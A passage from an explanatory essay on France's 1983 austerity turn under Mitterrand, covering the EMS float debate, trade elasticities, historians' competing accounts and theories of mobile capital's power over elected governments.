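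Borrowers also paid more. Real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) had been negative in the 1970s. A firm that borrowed at 10 per cent while prices rose by 12 per cent gained from its debt, but once inflation fell to 3 per cent, the same loan cost it 7 per cent a year in real terms. De Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry find that real long-term rates jumped in the second half of the 1980s and reached 7 per cent between 1990 and 1992. They link the rise to both financial deregulation and the fixed exchange rate, and the last increase to German reunification. According to Fournier, French and German interest rates moved almost exactly together by the end of the 1980s.

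Competitive disinflation did not quickly restore French industry's trade position. Paquier and Bonnaz (1993), in *Les échanges extérieurs de la France depuis 1980*, find that the balance in manufactured goods worsened from 1984 to 1990 and recovered only in 1991 and 1992. They conclude that the external constraint weighed heavily on French growth throughout the 1980s. Even after staying in the EMS and accepting austerity, France still had to worry that faster growth would bring in too many imports.

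*The Persistent Failure of French Democratic Socialism* makes a much larger claim. It compares France with a weighted average of other countries, chosen to resemble France before 1981, and estimates that France would have been about 26 per cent richer by 1996 if Mitterrand had not been elected. That would mean losing about 1.6 percentage points of growth a year for fifteen years. Such a loss is hard to find during the expansion, when France grew faster than West Germany. The method also attributes to the election everything that later set France apart from the comparison countries, so it cannot separate the effects of the 1981 programme from those of austerity or of the decision to stay in the EMS.

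### What a cheaper franc does to a trade deficit

To judge whether leaving the EMS would have cost less, one has to know how the trade deficit would have responded to a fall in the franc. Suppose France imports goods worth 100 and exports goods worth 85, so its deficit is 15. The franc then falls until foreign currency costs 10 per cent more. Foreign suppliers set their prices in their own currencies, and French exporters set theirs in francs. Until customers change the amounts they buy, imports cost 110 and exports still earn 85:

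*110 − 85 = 25*

Measured in foreign currency, which France would have had to borrow or take from its reserves, the deficit rises from 15 to almost 23.

Over the next year or so, French buyers turn to domestic goods and foreigners buy more from France. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.6 for both imports and exports, French buyers import 6 per cent less and foreigners buy 6 per cent more:

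*(110 × 0.94) − (85 × 1.06) = 103.4 − 90.1 = 13.3*

If both elasticities are only 0.3, the deficit settles at a higher level than before:

*(110 × 0.97) − (85 × 1.03) = 106.7 − 87.6 = 19.1*

On a graph, the trade balance in the first case dips and then climbs above its starting point, which gives the J-curve its name. It climbs that far only if the two elasticities add up to more than 1, which is called the Marshall-Lerner condition. They add up to 1.2 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The threshold is exactly 1 only for small changes in a country whose trade starts in balance. In this example it is about 1.03.

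Even with the higher elasticities, France would have to borrow before it benefited. If nobody changed their purchases for 15 months, the extra deficits would add up to 12.5, and the later improvement of 1.7 a year would take more than seven years to offset them. Customers adjust gradually, so the cost would be smaller. But some exporters might use the cheaper franc to increase their profit margins instead of cutting their prices abroad, which would delay the improvement.

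### Whether France could afford to float in March 1983

Floating the franc in March 1983 would have been dangerous because of the early part of the J-curve, when a weaker currency makes imports more expensive but exports have not yet grown. France would have had only borrowed reserves to pay for the more expensive imports and debt. Eloire and Dallery criticize the case for austerity but accept that the advisers were right about this short-term risk and that France might have needed help from the IMF.

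The size of the risk depended on how far the franc would fall. Sautter expected it to fall about 10 per cent, not much more than the 7.6 per cent by which the March realignment lowered its central rate against the mark. If he was right, most of the rise in import prices would have happened whether France stayed in the EMS or left. But a realignment set a new floor that other central banks had to help defend. Without that floor, a floating franc could have fallen well beyond 10 per cent if holders lost confidence.

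Lenders already feared another devaluation in October 1982, four months after the second. Fournier reports that one-month deposits in francs that month paid up to 32 percentage points a year more in London than in Paris, even on a monthly average.

Floating the franc would have removed some of this pressure, because once it had fallen far enough, speculators would have had less to gain by selling it. But if people expected French prices to keep rising five percentage points a year faster than German prices, and the franc to fall in step, lenders would have kept demanding about five points more interest on francs than on marks. Even outside the EMS, the government would have had to slow wage and price increases to bring that premium down.

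The evening visitors could have answered that France would keep its exchange controls, which might again have held Paris interest rates well below London rates while the franc fell. This weakens Camdessus's reported warning that floating would force interest rates up. But France would still have needed foreign currency to pay for its trade deficit.

### One large devaluation

The most prominent criticism of the March decision at the time came from the American economist Robert Eisner, who delivered a report in July 1983 at the request of Michel Rocard, the minister of planning. In Bruno Amable's account, on which Eloire and Dallery rely, Eisner blamed an "obsession" with the balance of payments for ill-advised austerity. He would have let the franc float to encourage growth and investment. He argued that French growth and unemployment were similar to those of other developed countries, and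 that other countries would probably keep running trade deficits too.

Eisner objected to the EMS on the grounds that sovereign countries cannot keep their currencies moving together while their economic policies diverge. He was right that the French and German policies of 1981 and 1982 did not fit a common exchange rate. But the comparison with other deficit countries does not resolve Guigou's worry about who would lend France foreign currency. The United States could finance a large deficit by borrowing in dollars, while France had to repay much of its debt in a currency it could not issue.

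Eisner also thought that France would have done better to threaten to leave the EMS and float. Mitterrand had come close to this in March, when he left his partners unsure whether France would stay, and West Germany had agreed to revalue the mark by 5.5 per cent. France had therefore already obtained some of what such a threat could achieve.

Jean Denizet regretted that the government had not devalued by 15 to 20 per cent in 1981, and he called the EMS a "machine for dramatising the inevitable". Because its members did not coordinate their economic policies, they had to change their exchange rates from time to time, and the system turned each change into a crisis. In October 1983 he also told officials that France had largely rebuilt its reserves, so the franc would not fall sharply if France left the EMS at the end of the year. He may have been right by then, but the reserves had recovered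 after France stayed in the EMS, adopted austerity and borrowed from the Community, so leaving would have been more dangerous in March.

Supporters of a single large devaluation could point to 1958 and 1969. Eloire and Dallery find a spectacular improvement in the trade balance in the months after both. They put the devaluation of 1969 at 17.5 per cent, but Fournier gives the official figure of 11.1 per cent. Two months later West Germany revalued the mark by 9.3 per cent, so the price of a mark in francs rose by:

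*1.093 ÷ 0.889 − 1 = 23 per cent*

The 1969 change was more than twice the largest single change of 1981 to 1983, but less than the 30 per cent that the three changes of those years produced together. The Socialists' devaluations were therefore large enough in total, and differed from 1969 mainly in coming in three steps.

The 1969 devaluation had good results. According to Fournier, unemployment was 2.1 per cent in the third quarter of that year and 2.6 per cent a year later, while real wages continued to rise. Inflation rose but then levelled off. The government had combined the devaluation with strict price controls and tighter monetary and budget policy. Britain also devalued in the late 1960s, but it failed to control wages, and by 1971 its inflation was above 9 per cent with little extra growth. A French devaluation in May 1981, combined with higher wages and public spending, might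 have turned out more like the British one.

### Waiting for foreign recovery

Alain Boublil instead wanted France to continue its expansion until its trading partners recovered and bought more French goods. By then, he expected, the effects of the 1981 measures would be fading and French imports would grow more slowly. Foreign economies did recover, and research on French trade offers some support for his reasoning.

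Charles, Dallery and Marie (2020), in *The slowing of growth in France*, study how fast the country could grow without running into trade deficits. They use Thirlwall's law, which in its simplest form says:

*growth rate with balanced trade = growth of exports ÷ income elasticity of imports*

The income elasticity of imports is the percentage by which imports rise when national income rises by 1 per cent. If exports grow by 6 per cent a year, the economy can grow by 3 per cent a year with balanced trade when the elasticity is 2, but by only 2 per cent when it is 3. Charles and colleagues find that France's income elasticity of imports rose substantially as it became more integrated into Europe, while its export growth collapsed.

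Eloire and Dallery also conclude from these estimates that France did not meet the Marshall-Lerner condition between 1961 and 1993, so devaluation alone would not have improved the trade balance. They find that French imports and exports responded much more strongly to changes in income than in price. Dallery worked on both studies, so the second applies the first and does not independently confirm it.

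In the earlier example with the lower price elasticities of 0.3, a 10 per cent rise in the price of foreign currency increased the deficit from 15 to 19. If the exchange rate instead stays the same, foreign incomes grow by 3 per cent and the income elasticity of exports is 2 (an illustrative figure), exports rise by 6 per cent, from 85 to about 90, and the deficit falls from 15 to about 10. If French incomes also grow by 3 per cent, and imports have the same income elasticity, imports rise from 100 to 106 and the deficit grows to about 16.

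The estimates therefore favour waiting over a large devaluation, provided foreign countries grow faster than France. They also help explain why austerity improved the trade balance so quickly, since reducing French incomes also reduces imports. Eloire and Dallery emphasise the support for Boublil and say less about this.

The estimates warrant caution because they are averages over more than thirty years, and French exports grew unusually well in 1983 after two devaluations. Eloire and Dallery also suggest that a devaluation might encourage firms to invest and so make trade more responsive to prices in the long run. In that case, elasticities estimated from past data would understate what a cheaper franc could do.

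Boublil's plan also needed lenders. De Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry put the current-account deficit at more than 2 per cent of GDP after the expansion. If exports had grown as they did in 1983 and 1984, while imports had continued to rise by 3.6 per cent a year, a deficit of 2 per cent would have fallen only slowly:

*1983: 2.0 − 0.20 × (4.7 − 3.6) = 1.8 per cent*

*1984: 1.8 − 0.20 × (6.8 − 3.6) = 1.2 per cent*

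In Delors's plan of March 1983, 65 billion francs was about 2 per cent of output. At that ratio, France would have had to borrow nearly 60 billion francs to cover the deficit of 1983. It had borrowed 90 billion abroad in 1982, so the amount was not impossible. But the calculation leaves out changes in prices and assumes that nobody speculates against the franc while France waits for exports to recover. Another run on the currency could have used up the borrowed reserves before they did.

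Fournier thinks a country like France could in principle have carried deficits of this size, but it lacked the confidence of financial markets, so he calls the expansion "premature". His view supports Boublil on the size of the deficit and Guigou on the difficulty of financing it.

### What ministers could have known

In March 1983 nobody in Paris could know how strong the recovery would be. American growth would reach 4.6 per cent that year and 7.2 per cent the next, and American imports would rise by 40 per cent over the two years. Eloire and Dallery acknowledge that there were already signs of recovery, but that they were much harder to read then than they are now. Ministers also had good reason to distrust optimistic forecasts, since every forecast published in 1981 had predicted a recovery in 1982. Boublil was asking them to count on a recovery again, this time with smaller reserves.

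The advisers who warned of bankruptcy could have known that part of the trade deficit was temporary. Devaluations usually take time to improve the trade balance, as Vignon had pointed out in 1981, so they had grounds to expect the devaluation of June 1982 to begin helping in the second half of 1983. Their more urgent problem was whether France could pay its bills until then.

Ministers did not have the elasticity estimates, which Charles, Dallery and Marie published almost forty years later. Knowing that French trade responded weakly to prices would have given them an argument against floating. It would have supported waiting only if they had also known that foreign growth was about to return.

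They knew that reducing inflation would raise unemployment. In May 1982 Attali wrote that bringing it down faster would have put 500,000 more people out of work and lowered working-class households' purchasing power. They could not know that unemployment would remain so high for the rest of the decade, or that cheaper oil would help reduce inflation in 1986. Nor could they foresee German reunification, which pushed French real interest rates up again after 1990.

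Floating the franc in March 1983 would have been a serious gamble, because France was relying on borrowed reserves and exports would have taken time to respond. The evidence available then was enough to justify rejecting a float, but not every part of the austerity plan. Two months later, Stasse insisted that France had no alternative. He was probably right about the immediate choice between floating and staying, but ministers could have stayed in the EMS and cut demand by less than 2 per cent of output.

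At the time, many people expected the cuts to be too small. In late May 1983 White reported a remark that Delors's plan would probably have to be tightened, and that most Socialists did not want to apply it even as it stood. France had promised West Germany to restore its balance of payments within two years, and by the end of 1983 its trade was already almost in balance. A milder plan would have closed the deficit more slowly, but France might still have kept its promise with fewer job losses.

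## How explanations of the reversal have changed

Mauroy's government denied reversing its policy. Ministers presented the plan of March 1983 as the next step in the policy of 1981. They said they had raised wages and benefits and would now make French firms more competitive. Shortly after he left office in July 1984, Mauroy argued in *La Revue politique et parlementaire* that the expansion had been deliberately moderate, and that forecasters in France and abroad had expected world growth to return in 1982. He also wanted to break with the Socialist habit of carrying out costly reforms and then losing power, as Léon Blum had done after 1936 and Guy Mollet after 1956.

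Party members found this hard to accept. Lionel Jospin, the party's first secretary, gave them a different account. He called austerity a "parenthesis" and said the government had to restore the balance of the economy and would then return to its own policy. Jospin used the word to defend the plan of June 1982, although people usually associate it with March 1983. Party members had therefore probably seen a change of policy by June 1982.

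Jospin's papers suggest that he meant what he said. In November 1982 he told the party's executive, with Mauroy in the room, that France still needed a "minimal dose of Keynesianism". In July 1983 he objected to Delors's proposal to fund social security with a 2 per cent tax on all incomes, because Socialists believed that the rich should pay a larger share. But by November 1984 he was telling critics that "we cannot return to the policy of the first period".

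The opposition said the Socialists had finally accepted what everyone else already knew. Raymond Barre said there had never been a greater intellectual reversal among men so certain of their arguments. He had reason to exaggerate the change, since a complete reversal would vindicate his own policy. After the right won the parliamentary elections of 1986, only a few of Mitterrand's supporters, including Jacques Attali, still argued that the policy had been continuous.

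### How March 1983 became the U-turn

Academic writers were at first more careful than politicians. In 1987 the political scientist Peter Hall called March 1983 an important symbol, but he placed it within a longer sequence. He also distinguished Mauroy's fight against inflation from the more liberal policy of his successor, Laurent Fabius. By 1990, however, Hall was writing that few decisions had been so significant.

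That year the journalists Pierre Favier and Michel Martin-Rolland published *La Décennie Mitterrand*, a history that many later memoirs drew on. They described a "cultural revolution" among leading Socialists, which they said Mitterrand had concealed by refusing to admit that he had changed course.

Three former ministers helped to establish this version, and each had something to gain from it. Delors portrayed himself as the forerunner of austerity in a 1985 book of interviews, and did so more strongly in 1994, when he was a possible presidential candidate. He could claim the credit if March 1983 was the turning point, because his staff and the president's advisers had written that month's plan, while Mauroy's staff had written most of the June 1982 plan.

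Michel Rocard wanted to show that he had been right to warn against the original programme. Jean-Pierre Chevènement, who broke with the party in the early 1990s, saw March 1983 as the end of the hopes of 1981. A dramatic break in March 1983 suited all three men, although they disagreed about whether the change had been good for France. Their agreement about its date is therefore weaker evidence than it can seem.

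### Had officials already changed their minds?

In 1994 the political scientist Bruno Jobert and the economist Bruno Théret shifted attention from ministers to civil servants. They argued that senior finance ministry officials had adopted neoliberal and monetarist ideas in the second half of the 1970s. Neoliberalism is a loose term for doctrines that favour relying on markets and competition and protecting them from political interference. Monetarists believe that governments should fight inflation mainly by controlling the money supply. On this account, officials had decided which policies were reasonable before the Socialists took office, and the plan of 1983 gave their views the approval of an elected left-wing government. Jobert and Théret called this approval the "republican consecration" of neoliberalism.

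Some people in the government had the same impression at the time. Alain Boublil complained in an April 1982 note, which Eloire and Dallery found, that the budget directorate did not accept the new policy and that the men in place had been trained in their predecessors' philosophy. The governor of the Banque de France, Renaud de la Genière, was prepared to resign over government spending.

Opposing a large deficit does not make someone a neoliberal. The head of the finance ministry's forecasting department had recommended a modest stimulus in May 1981. Although the Banque de France had set targets for the money supply since 1973, which resembles monetarism, the economic historian Éric Monnet found that its economists doubted such targets would work. They also did not believe that inflation always had monetary causes.

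French financial reform after 1984 is a bigger problem for Jobert and Théret's account. Pierre Bérégovoy, by then finance minister, deregulated the financial sector rapidly and against the Treasury's advice. If Treasury officials had converted to neoliberalism in the 1970s, they should have welcomed his reforms.

### What the archives changed

About forty historians attended a 1999 conference on Mitterrand's first years in office, and the economic historians could read most of his economic advisers' papers. They found that the government had deliberately kept the stimulus small. Jean-Charles Asselain called it a "midget" reflation. Mauroy had already spoken of *rigueur* in his first major speech to parliament, on 8 July 1981. One of his advisers, Henri Guillaume, had told him that higher benefits would not help reduce unemployment.

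The measures of March 1983 were at least the third step towards austerity, after Delors's spending freeze of October 1981 and the plan of June 1982. The historian Mathieu Fulla therefore describes the reversal as gradual, beginning in late 1981 and ending when Fabius replaced Mauroy in July 1984.

These conclusions are close to Mauroy's 1984 defence, and people who had worked for Mitterrand had some part in the research. The Institut François Mitterrand helped to organise the conference, and Jean-Louis Bianco, the former secretary general of the Élysée, co-edited a collection of the new work in 2001. But the most important finding, that the stimulus was smaller than Chirac's, does not depend on them, because Fonteneau and Gubian had already shown it in 1985.

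Fulla also denies that Mauroy's policy was neoliberal. The government nationalised banks and industrial groups in 1982 and then tried to protect them from its own budget cuts. Anicet Le Pors, one of its four Communist ministers, extended civil servants' legal protections. The culture budget grew, and ministers kept talking to the unions. As unemployment rose, the government increased social benefits to soften the effect of factory closures.

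In March 1983, the French government imposed its strictest exchange controls and forced better-off taxpayers to lend it money. The measures that people usually associate with neoliberalism came later. Fabius spoke of modernising industry within an open European market, and argued that the state was worse than private firms at production and banking. Bérégovoy deregulated finance while Fabius was prime minister, and the conservative government of 1986 to 1988 continued deregulating and sold state-owned companies. The Single European Act, which committed the Community's members to a common market without internal barriers, dates from 1986.

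Fulla's critics can reply that a gradual process may still contain a decisive moment. Ministers could have undone the spending freeze of October 1981 in the next budget. The decision to stay in the EMS was much harder to undo, because France made agreements with its partners and borrowed from them on the basis of that decision. Leaving was a real possibility until 21 March 1983, and the Élysée had a detailed plan for it.

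They can also object to his definition. Mauroy's government was plainly not neoliberal if the word means privatisation, deregulation and hostility to unions. But if it means putting low inflation ahead of employment and making wages bear much of the adjustment, the turn had begun by June 1982, when the government stopped wages from following past inflation. That reply strengthens the charge of neoliberalism but weakens the claim that everything changed in March 1983.

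### West Germany as the model

Laurent Warlouzet argues that the French wanted to bring their economy closer to West Germany's, with sound money and free trade but without dismantling the welfare state. He agrees with Fulla that they were not copying Margaret Thatcher. He sees March 1983 as a victory for free trade rather than for a neoliberal programme of welfare cuts and large-scale privatisation. France persuaded its partners to revalue their currencies and lend it money, and kept most of the social reforms of 1981.

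The forecasting department had praised "the German example" even before the first austerity plan, despite the unemployment that Helmut Schmidt's tight budgets had caused. It admired how a deficit limit let the German government take a firm position in parliament and in negotiations abroad. This praise is better evidence than the two columns in which Élisabeth Guigou contrasted "Thatcher" and "Us", because she was preparing arguments to defend a policy the government had already chosen.

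Critics of this account can point out that West Germany had its own version of neoliberalism. Ordoliberals, whose ideas had influenced its economic policy since the war, wanted a strong state to set and enforce rules for competition. Anyone who considers ordoliberalism a form of neoliberalism can accept all of Warlouzet's evidence and still say that France took a neoliberal turn under West German influence. His account is stronger on social policy, since workers kept their fifth week of holiday and the right to retire at 60.

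### A network of advisers

Sociologists have tried to explain how supporters of austerity won the argument inside the government. In *France's 1983 "turn toward austerity" as a regulatory process*, Eloire (2020) identified 34 people who took part in the debate, including Mitterrand, seven ministers, advisers, senior officials and a few outsiders. He included anyone known to have taken at least one position, and stopped searching when new sources produced no new names. He then used archives, memoirs and journalists' books to establish what each person thought at three dates.

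To study how these people worked together, he drew a link between any two who belonged to the same office at the same time. He added links between ministers and the prime minister, within the president's circle, and between people whom memoirs described as friends or allies. The table gives his figures. The last two rows come from his totals and from an index he reports:

*index = (links between offices − links within offices) ÷ all links*

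| | May 1981 | June 1982 | March 1983 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| For stimulus | 14 | 11 | 9 |
| For austerity | 6 | 17 | 21 |
| No known position | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| In favour of leaving the EMS | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Against leaving the EMS | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| All links | 67 | 76 | 89 |
| Links within offices | 52 | 55 | 35 |
| Links between offices | 15 | 21 | 54 |

François-Xavier Stasse at the Élysée began working with Jean Peyrelevade in the prime minister's office and Philippe Lagayette, a close colleague of Delors at the finance ministry. The three men connected groups that had separately reached similar conclusions, though the groups did not trust one another at first. Mauroy once sent Mitterrand a memo in favour of austerity and took care to hide it from Attali, who says he agreed with it.

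By early 1983 five of the president's advisers (Attali, Bianco, Guigou, Stasse and Christian Sautter) were meeting every day to refine their case. The evening visitors, who wanted to float the franc, met only with Mitterrand and had different aims. Jean Riboud hoped to free French companies from European constraints, while ministers such as Chevènement mainly wanted to loosen the limits on monetary policy.

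Eloire also compared the participants' ages, education and careers. The early supporters of austerity were mostly younger officials from the elite schools and the senior civil service, while supporters of stimulus had more often made their careers in politics. People who came to support austerity by June 1982 tended to have backgrounds similar to those of its early supporters. He attributes part of the change to this similarity, because similar people tend to develop similar opinions.

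The figures are weaker evidence of persuasion than they seem. The austerity camp gained fifteen members between 1981 and 1983, but the stimulus camp lost only five. The number of people with no known position fell by ten, which accounts for the rest of the gain. Some of those ten may have favoured austerity all along without leaving a record of it.

Eloire's rules for drawing links also affect his results. He did not systematically connect the evening visitors with one another because he considered them a mixed group, although they met regularly for months. If he had treated the nine of them like colleagues in an office, he would have added as many as 36 links to a network of 89, and the stimulus camp would have looked much more united.

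The advisers' similar backgrounds may even have made them less convincing to Mitterrand. Guigou recalled that he distrusted financiers and technocrats, and thought it natural that people from the same school and background would agree. To persuade him, the advisers probably needed support from people he saw differently, such as Fabius, a graduate of the elite schools who was also a politician close to the president.

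### How the advisers made their case

Eloire and Dallery studied the same dispute through the notes themselves. They collected about 170 documents and analysed 46 closely, looking for the statistics advisers cited, the goals they held and the theories behind their reasoning. They conclude that supporters of austerity changed the terms of the debate by treating France's difference from other countries as a fault, making the exchange rate a goal of policy, and choosing indicators that made the situation look worse.

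The order of priorities did change. The 1981 programme had put employment first, but that November Daniel Lebègue, an adviser to Mauroy, was already naming inflation as a second priority. In April 1982 his colleague Jacques Fournier warned that going further in this direction might mean giving up the original aim. A few weeks earlier, Stasse had argued for a tight budget to protect the franc. Governments normally adjust the exchange rate to help trade or growth, but Eloire and Dallery point out that Stasse was proposing to adjust the budget to help the exchange rate.

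But others had treated the franc's value as a goal before him. The Socialists had promised to defend it in their twentieth proposition, and Mitterrand had refused to devalue in May 1981 for political reasons. The advisers made this goal more important and gave up more to achieve it.

The criticism of the advisers' choice of indicators is only partly fair. They could have explained that some of the trade deficit was temporary, but they were right to concentrate on foreign-exchange reserves, which showed how long France could keep paying for its imports.

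Eloire and Dallery found little sign of a common economic doctrine. In May 1983 Stasse wrote that supply creates demand, the opposite of the Keynesian view, but in December he still blamed inflation on excessive demand, as a Keynesian might. The month before, he had scribbled "long live monetarism, the exact science!" on a Treasury note. Jean-Baptiste de Foucauld, an adviser to Delors, complained that people called him a monetarist.

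The advisers began to refer to economic schools in their notes only after March 1983, and they rarely did so explicitly. The timing suggests that they were looking for theories to justify a policy they had already adopted. Believers in the conversion thesis could answer that people seldom name the assumptions they take for granted. The sample is also uneven. It comes from the files of Stasse, Guigou, Sautter and Bianco, so notes by Boublil and other opponents appear mainly where one of these four kept a copy.

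### Testing the explanations against the dates

The external constraint explains well why the reversal came in March 1983. The advisers' warnings about debt and the IMF became urgent between December 1982 and February 1983, and the run on the franc followed in March. The constraint also helps explain why each earlier round of austerity came with a devaluation. It is a weaker explanation of why France stayed in the EMS once the danger had passed.

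A discovery by Matus Halas illustrates this difficulty. He found notes from late July 1983 in which Stasse, who in March had argued strongly against leaving the EMS, advised Mitterrand to use the summer break to leave it quietly. Stasse argued that the franc had stabilised and that France could now modernise its industry without the limits the system imposed. He added that Guigou agreed. When Halas later interviewed Stasse and Bianco, neither remembered the notes.

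If Stasse was sincere, he had opposed leaving the EMS in March because France was short of reserves, not because he had converted to the EMS on principle or made membership an end in itself, as Eloire and Dallery suggest. His notes therefore support the view that the shortage really did constrain France in March. They also show that by July even a leading defender of the March decision thought France had a choice, and Mitterrand chose to stay.

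The explanation that Socialists converted to new ideas fits the dates less well, partly because many of the supposed converts had held similar views for years. At the party's Metz congress in April 1979, Rocard's motion won 20.4 per cent of the vote and Mauroy's 13.6 per cent, according to *Le « tournant de la rigueur » comme processus régulatoire*, a French version of Eloire's study (2020). Both motions favoured economic rigour and respect for the EMS, so about a third of the party had supported this policy two years before taking office. Delors had led a group of experts who proposed revising the Common Programme in 1978. When he and Mauroy jointly backed austerity in 1982, they were returning to views they had put aside for the election.

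The wider party changed its mind only after the decision of March 1983. Jospin was still defending Keynesian policies in late 1982 and did not rule out a return to them until 1984. A change in beliefs therefore explains the policies of Fabius and Bérégovoy better than it explains the decision itself.

The advisers' campaign best explains the first austerity plan, in June 1982, because Mauroy and Delors formed their alliance shortly before it. But Mitterrand hesitated for another nine months. The advisers seem to have influenced him mainly through other people. They had convinced Mauroy, and when Mauroy refused to take France out of the EMS, Mitterrand had no government ready to do it.

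Another explanation emphasises the Cold War. In January 1983 Mitterrand told the West German parliament that he supported the deployment of American missiles in Europe, which many Germans opposed. The historian Frédéric Bozo argues that staying in the EMS further signalled to Helmut Kohl's new government that France was committed to Europe. This helps explain why leaving would have been damaging and why Kohl was willing to help. But a month after the speech, Mitterrand asked for Giscard's statement on leaving the Snake, so solidarity with Bonn had not yet settled whether France would stay.

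Mitterrand had valued the EMS as a symbol of European cooperation since 1981, when he was still expanding the economy. Because this motive stayed the same, it cannot by itself explain why he changed his economic policy. It may explain why he changed that policy rather than leave the EMS, and why he did not follow Stasse's advice in July.

### 1983 in French politics since then

The view that the reversal was a betrayal persisted because of what later Socialist governments did. Jospin's government privatised many companies between 1997 and 2002, and François Hollande cut business taxes and loosened employment law between 2012 and 2017. Left-wing critics saw these decisions as continuing what began in March 1983. In 2021, on the fortieth anniversary of Mitterrand's election, the news site *Mediapart* called the austerity plan one of the founding acts of French neoliberalism. Commentators on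 the right still described the 1981 expansion as one of the country's worst economic mistakes.

*The Defeat of François Mitterrand’s Reform Program Still Haunts the French Left*, an article in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, traces the left's defeat in the 2022 presidential election to Mitterrand's "capitulation to neoliberalism". Phenomenal World's *François Mitterrand’s Austerity Turn* (2021) also describes a U-turn, which it presents as the start of almost forty years of economic liberalisation. It lists a 40 per cent increase in the minimum wage among the government's early reforms, although the rise of June 1981 was 10 per cent. The higher figure makes the initial expansion look larger and the reversal sharper.

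The former participants interviewed by Phenomenal World put more emphasis on constraint. François Morin, who had advised Mauroy, said reform was impossible as long as global markets could attack the currency. Le Pors thought France had "no leverage to change the course of things". Both men had served the government, so the explanation that it had no choice spares them some of the blame.

Historians' doubts about a sudden U-turn have begun to reach a wider public. *Le choix du chômage*, a comic book by the journalist Benoît Collombat and the cartoonist Damien Cuvillier, came out in 2021 and sold more than 45,000 copies. It dates the first signs of austerity to late 1981 and the neoliberal turn to later in the decade, much as Fulla does. But it is far more critical of the politicians, and accuses French governments since Georges Pompidou's presidency of protecting investors and savers at the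 expense of the unemployed.

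## What the case was taken to show about mobile capital and elected governments

Observers outside France took the reversal as evidence that once owners can move their money across borders, voters can no longer choose policies that owners dislike. Abdelal (2006), in *Writing the rules of global finance*, calls the turn of 1983 an admission of defeat for the socialist project. In his view, Mitterrand had succeeded only in discrediting Keynesian expansion and redistribution as an option for the rest of Europe.

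One episode cannot prove a general rule, but France looked like a hard test of the markets' power over governments. Mitterrand had a seven-year term and a majority in parliament, and his government owned the major banks and ran some of the strictest exchange controls in Western Europe. If investors could defeat a government like that, weaker ones would presumably have even less chance. But the government was short of foreign currency, and the same programme might have got further with ample reserves.

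### Lindblom's "prison"

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom published his article "The Market as Prison" in 1982, before the third devaluation, so later readers could fit the French reversal to his theory. The political theorist Colin Farrelly summarises Lindblom's argument in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007).

Lindblom starts from the fact that a government in a market economy can forbid firms to do things but can only induce them to invest or hire. Suppose a manufacturer can earn 10 per cent by lending his money and expects 12 per cent from building a workshop. A new law then raises his labour costs and cuts the workshop's expected return to 9 per cent. He lends the money instead, and the fifty people he would have hired stay out of work. If thousands of owners make the same calculation, unemployment rises, voters blame the government, and ministers drop the law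 or lose the next election.

Nobody in this sequence has to conspire against the government, and the manufacturer may even have voted for it. Lindblom therefore called the punishment automatic, and thought it protected the market from reform better than any organised lobby could. Farrelly's example is doubling the minimum wage overnight, which might attract some voters but which no party would do. Lindblom thought the market allowed some change, but he concluded that no market society could be fully democratic, even though no democracy had ever arisen without a market.

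Owners can also make threats. Good Authority, a political science website, quotes the Swedish industrialist Jacob Wallenberg, who warned before an election that entrepreneurs might leave the country. Duck of Minerva's *Structural Power in Latin America* points out that policymakers may rule out a reform simply because they think it will hurt investment, before anyone has cancelled a project. This makes the theory hard to test, because the pressure would be most effective when governments gave way before any investment was lost, and ministers' fears might be wrong. The same study of Latin American tax policy found that business often failed to block tax increases, so owners' power over investment does not settle every dispute.

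Some economists describe the mechanism with approval. Obstfeld and Taylor (1998) write in *The Great Depression as a Watershed* that the threat of a massive capital outflow may usefully discipline policymakers and limit unsound policies, though Lindblom would have asked who decides which policies are unsound.

France only partly fits Lindblom's argument. Some owners moved wealth abroad in 1981, but French firms had begun cutting investment long before the election, and the government's expansionary policy raised growth and employment in 1982. The government changed course because it was running out of foreign currency, partly because of the trade deficit. Unemployment, which Lindblom saw as the punishment for such policies, rose mostly after the government had changed course.

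### A tax that leaves investment alone

Lindblom assumed that redistribution would reduce the return on investment. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) tested that assumption with a formal model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*. They asked whether every government under capitalism has to protect the essential claims of the owners of productive wealth, as both Marxist and neoclassical theorists had argued.

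The political scientists Wallerstein and Przeworski found that, once a government's policy is in place, suitable taxes and transfers can make almost any division of consumption between owners and wage earners compatible with continued private investment. In a later article, *Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (1995), they specify that governments should tax uninvested profits.

A simplified example shows why this works. A company owner has 100 francs of profit and can earn 10 per cent by investing it. The government takes 40 per cent of any profit he does not invest. If he takes the money out now, he keeps 60 francs. If he invests it, he pays no tax this year and has 110 francs next year, of which he keeps 66. He has given up 60 francs to get 66, a return of 10 per cent, exactly what he would have earned without the tax. In general:

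*return after tax = (1 + return before tax) × (1 − next year's tax rate) ÷ (1 − this year's tax rate) − 1*

If the tax rate stays the same, the government could take 70 per cent and pass the money to wage earners without changing the owner's reason to invest. An ordinary tax on all profits, by contrast, takes 40 of his 100 francs before he can invest them, then 40 per cent of the 6 francs he earns on the rest, which cuts his return to 6 per cent.

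The difficulty comes when owners expect a change. If the owner thinks the rate will rise from 40 to 50 per cent next year, his return is:

*1.10 × 0.50 ÷ 0.60 − 1 = −8.3 per cent*

The owner does better to take the money out now. Even an expected rise to about 45.5 per cent wipes out his return. Przeworski and Wallerstein therefore conclude that a policy that does not harm investment once in force can still reduce investment while owners are waiting for it to take effect.

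Open borders make the waiting period more dangerous. At a steady tax rate of 40 per cent, the owner could pay his tax, invest the remaining 60 francs abroad at 10 per cent and have 66 francs, the same as at home. If he expects the domestic rate to rise to 50 per cent, investing at home leaves him with 55 francs, while investing abroad still gives him 66 if the tax authorities cannot tax the money there. The main result of the 1995 article is that mobility limits the taxation of capital more tightly only when investors expect taxes to rise. Wallerstein and Przeworski therefore doubt that mobile capital explains why most rich countries had cut their top tax rates since 1975.

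A party has to announce its plans to win a mandate for them, which is awkward for elected governments because it also warns the owners of capital. The French left had published its list of firms to nationalise in 1972, nine years before it could act on it. Goodman and Pauly (1993) mention in *The Obsolescence of Capital Controls?* that Pierre Moussa, the head of the financial group Paribas, tried to sell majority control to investors in Switzerland and Luxembourg before the state could take the group over.

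A government could reduce the damage by acting as soon as it takes office and then promising not to go further. This would work only if owners believed the promise and tax inspectors stopped them from reporting personal spending, such as buying a yacht, as investment.

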